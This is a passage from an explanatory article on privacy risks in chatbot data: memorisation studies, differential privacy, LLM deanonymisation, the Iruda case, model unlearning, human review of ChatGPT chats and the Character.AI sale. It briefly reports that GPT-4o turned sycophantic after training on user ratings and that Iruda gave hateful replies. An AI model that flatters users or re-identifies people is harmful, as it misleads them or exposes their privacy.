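| Web pages about mathematics | 0.31% |
| Computer code | 2.56% |
| Conversations with chatbots | 4.09% |
| Emails from the company Enron | 4.59% |

The model memorised conversations about 270 times as often as web pages. Borkar and colleagues suggest that most of the memorised conversation and email text was duplicated or came from templates. A stock phrase that thousands of people paste into a chatbot isn't private, though a template can also contain somebody's address. The 4% memorisation rate therefore doesn't show what share of people's secrets would leak.

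The researchers also trained a classifier to predict, before fine-tuning, which passages a model would memorise. For web pages, checking the 1% of the data rated riskiest would catch 94.6% of the memorised passages. For conversations, it would catch only 7.2%, and checking the riskiest 10% would catch only 37.5%. A developer therefore can't count on finding the passages a model will memorise by checking a small part of a chat log.

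Larger models memorise more. Borkar and colleagues fitted curves to models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and estimated that doubling a model's size raises the share of memorised passages by 31% to 78%.

### How many repetitions it takes

In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to the fine-tuning data of four small models, each between 1 and 50 times, and then checked which ones the models would reproduce.

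They trained each model in three ways. Besides ordinary fine-tuning, they tried gradient clipping, which limits how far a single example can move the parameters in one step. The third method, differentially private training, clips in the same way and then adds random noise. The table gives the lowest number of repetitions tested at which a model reproduced at least half of the addresses and numbers:

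| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Clipping | Clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10 | 50 | Never |
| Gemma 2 2B | 10 | 20 | Never |
| Gemma 3 1B | 50 | 50 | Never |
| VaultGemma 1B | Never | Never | Never |

With the noise, none of the models reproduced any address or number, even after 50 repetitions. VaultGemma is a special case because its developers had already used differentially private training throughout pretraining.

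Differential privacy comes with a mathematical guarantee. If D and D′ are two datasets that differ by one example, M is the training method and S is any set of possible outcomes, then

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

A small ε means that adding or removing one example hardly changes what comes out of training. Noor and colleagues used an ε of 5 and a δ of 0.00001 in this comparison. Since e⁵ is about 148, the guarantee still allows an outcome to be 148 times as likely with the example as without it. The guarantee also covers only one example at a time. For a phone number that appears in 50 examples, the factor grows to e²⁵⁰, which is no protection. The zeros in the last column therefore apply to the tests that the researchers tried, and are better than the mathematics guarantees. This limit matters for chat logs because a group's members mention one another constantly, so one person's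 details can appear in many examples.

The models had also trained on 35,000 examples of picking out personal details and writing them down. An ordinary chatbot, which gets no such training, might need more repetitions before it leaked anything. The noise also made the models worse at their normal tasks, some more than others.

### Cheaper precautions

Removing duplicates is the simplest protection. In one experiment described in the survey, a model trained on the original data produced ten times as much memorised text as models trained after exact and near duplicates were removed. Removing near duplicates is important because they also contribute to memorisation, at about 0.8 times the rate of exact copies according to a 2024 finding that *Merlin* (2026) cites. People in chats rarely repeat themselves letter for letter. Someone who gives their address to five friends will probably phrase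 it five ways, and a program that looks for identical messages will keep all five.

*Hubble* (2025) trained models on data with controlled numbers of duplicates and found that they memorised less of the sensitive text when it was part of a larger collection or came early in training. *TRAP* (2026) found that, for sensitive details with no pattern to learn, most memorisation happened after the model had stopped improving on held-out text, so ending training at that point should reduce it.

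A hobbyist who fine-tunes a model on one Discord server creates nearly all the conditions that these results link to memorisation. The log is small, it comes last in training, and the model may need several passes over it before the bot sounds right. The resulting bot is more likely to repeat a member's phone number than a huge model trained on the same log midway through pretraining.

### Recognising people without their names

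Developers often replace names during cleaning, but a message can identify its writer without one. The invented message "can't raid tonight, moving mum into the flat over the bakery before the twins start school" contains no name, number or address, but anyone from the same town might still know who wrote it. Every further message from the same person narrows down who it could be.

Working out who is behind a pseudonym from what they write used to take a patient human reader. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, showed that language models can now do it for many people at once. Their system re-identified users of the forum Hacker News with high precision from pseudonymous profiles and conversations, and did the same for participants in interviews run by Anthropic. They conclude that "practical obscurity" no longer protects pseudonymous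 users.

Their results concern published text, so they apply most directly to released datasets. The researchers who published two billion Discord messages said they had anonymized them, but that may protect people much less than the word suggests. A trained model reveals less, because it repeats only fragments of its training text. The risk is greater when a bot imitates one member of a group, because the fragments then all come from the same person.

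### Iruda

Scatter Lab built the Korean chatbot Iruda from private messages. The company ran two apps, Text At and Science of Love. Science of Love users paid a fee and handed over their conversations from KakaoTalk, South Korea's popular messaging app, and the app told them how much affection the messages showed.

Scatter Lab then used the same messages for Iruda, which had the persona of a 20-year-old student. Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes two uses. The company trained its models on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users, or nearly 16,000 per user, without removing names, phone numbers or addresses. It also put 100 million messages from women in their twenties into a database, and Iruda answered people by choosing a message from it.

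Iruda could reveal private text without memorising it, because its replies came from a database of real messages that women had written to other people. If a message contained a friend's name, the chatbot could send it to a stranger unchanged. Methods that reduce memorisation would not have prevented this, but replacing the database with newly written replies would have, even with the same trained models.

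The chatbot launched in December 2020 and had more than 750,000 users within a month. Users soon complained about racist, homophobic and ableist replies. These replies are easier to explain than Tay's because they came from the database. Some of the women may have written hateful things in private, but a harmless message can also become hateful in a new context. "Ugh, I really can't stand them" might be about a pair of shoes, but it becomes hateful when the software picks it as the answer to a question about lesbians. Filtering the database for toxicity would remove messages that were hateful when written, but not messages like this one.

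That January, Choi's *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* reported that users of Science of Love had also begun to complain that their conversations had leaked, including real names. Scatter Lab suspended the service. An earlier leak did not involve Iruda's replies. From October 2019, the company had shared 1,431 KakaoTalk messages alongside AI models on GitHub, a site for publishing code. The messages revealed 22 first names and 34 locations, as well as people's gender and whether they were friends or partners.

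### What the regulator and the court decided

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) announced its decision on 28 April 2021. It found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. The penalties came to about 172 won (15 US cents) for each person whose messages went into the training data.

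The main question was whether those people had agreed. The apps' terms listed "New Service Development" among the purposes of collecting data, and Scatter Lab said there was "no legal issue" with its consent process. Civil groups objected that the login screen of Science of Love had only the line "By logging in, you agree to the privacy policy", as quoted in The Asia Business Daily. The PIPC ruled that users of a dating analysis app couldn't have foreseen a chatbot from the words "New Service Development", so they had not given explicit consent. It also objected that Scatter Lab had used messages in the reply database without disguising who sent them, according to *개인정보보호위원회의 ‘이루다’ 제재처분에 비추어 본 비정형 데이터 활용에 관한 법적 쟁점* (2021), an analysis of the case by the law firm Shin & Kim. The PIPC's chairman said that even the experts had disagreed.

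Better wording in the terms would have solved only part of the consent problem, because only one person in a conversation had to install the app. The other person may never have heard of Scatter Lab, which could not have obtained their consent through a login screen.

Some users sued, and on 12 June 2025 a court in Seoul ruled for them. It rejected Scatter Lab's defences that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot counted as scientific research (Hogan Lovells, *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*). It awarded each affected plaintiff between 100,000 and 400,000 won. *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit* (Lee, 2025) reported that July that Scatter Lab had appealed. The highest award is over 2,300 times the regulator's penalty per person. If the ruling stands and more users sue, private claims could deter companies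 far more than the fine did.

### Public posts, licences and deletion

Unlike private messages, posts on a public forum are written for strangers to read, though their writers didn't necessarily mean them to train a chatbot. On X, people who don't know they can opt out of training have in effect agreed to it.

Reddit earns money by licensing its users' posts. The Stochastic Parrot's *If Reddit Is the Gas of the AI Industry* (2026), a machine-written analysis of the company's financial filings, puts the revenue category that includes licensing at $140 million in 2025, about 6% of Reddit's total. Nearly all the value of the licences comes from two partners, and the filings contain no mention of payment to the people who wrote the posts. Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic over alleged scraping of comments is therefore partly a dispute about which company may profit from them. Users are concerned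 instead with whether they can withdraw their posts.

People mostly can't withdraw a post from a trained model. Deleting a post removes it from the site and perhaps from the next dataset. Dolma leaves out deleted posts, but this doesn't help someone who deletes a post after the data was collected. A model already trained on the post keeps whatever it learned from it. That can't be erased from a single place in the parameters, because every training step adjusts many of them at once and later steps change them again.

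A developer can block the model from repeating a phone number that someone posted, which may be all that person wants. To remove every effect of the post, the developer would have to retrain the model without it. No developer will do that for one comment about a lagging stream, and the comment's effect on the model's style is too small to detect. The case for retraining is much stronger when thousands of people never consented.

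Regulators can also order a company to destroy a model. In January 2025, PIPC (2025) announced that it had ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that estimated whether customers would have enough money in their accounts. Alipay had built the model on personal information that users had not agreed to share. Large language models are far more expensive to rebuild than credit models, and a regulator might hesitate to order the destruction of a language model that millions of people use every day.

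### Who reads ChatGPT conversations

People can read chat logs as well as train models on them. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), which draws on leaked internal documents, reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations. The contractors summarise what the user seems to want, then rate and criticise several possible replies. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

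The documents show contractors teaching ChatGPT to be less sycophantic. There is good reason for this work, because OpenAI had trouble with flattery after it trained GPT-4o on users' own thumbs-up ratings. A reviewer has no stake in hearing that a user's business plan is brilliant. But the reviewer has to read the plan, and many conversations are far more personal.

The contractors don't get usernames, but they sometimes get a summary of the user's past requests, which in some cases includes where the person lives. OpenAI says it first runs conversations through a program that removes personal information, and acknowledges that the program can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous private references. The program would probably leave the message about the flat over the bakery unchanged, since nothing in it looks like an identifier.

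ChatGPT users can opt out of training, but Cox found that some ask ChatGPT to keep what they write to itself, which suggests that they don't expect a human to read it. Someone who works with the prompts also doubted that users knew people might read them. If users don't know they are making a choice, not opting out doesn't show that they consent. The PIPC made a similar finding against Scatter Lab.

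### The sale of Character.AI

Companies can also be sold, along with their users' conversations. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, and many told the characters very private things. The company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale.

On 16 November Character.AI signed a contract to sell the app, the brand, the AI models and the users' chats to Smirks and Pangs for $10 million. Rijo (2026) examined the filing in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* and found that the deal depended on a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI made promises in the contract about users' consent and age checks, but those would lapse on the day of the sale. The buyer made no promises about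 privacy or safety afterwards.

Attorneys general from 41 states and Washington, D.C., opposed the sale of Character.AI users' private chats (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The Oregon attorney general's office explained the objection in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). The chats came from more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors, and some of the children had talked about self-harm and suicide. The buyer would not have to delete anyone's data on request and could resell the chats. The attorneys general also argued that Character.AI had promised users never to sell their data (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*).

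The terms the company announced on 2 December partly meet this objection. Smirks and Pangs is still the buyer, now for over $32 million, but it will receive no accounts or data belonging to users under 18 (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). Character.AI denies that this is a sale to a data buyer and says the chats have to move so that adults can keep their accounts, characters and chat histories.

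That is a fair reason to move the chats of people who want to keep using the app, but a poor one to move those of someone who left two years ago, and the company could have asked such people first. The company can also exclude minors only if it knows who they are, so the chats of a 15-year-old who signed up with a false birth date may be sold as an adult's. The announcement commits the buyer to "high safety and privacy standards", with no mention of whether the buyer may train on the chats.

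The sale also includes the AI models. Kentucky has accused Character.AI of "retroactively repurposing user data to fine tune" its language model, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. If that is true and the data included children's chats, the buyer could receive a model trained on conversations it isn't allowed to obtain. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and Character.AI expects to complete it around the end of the month.
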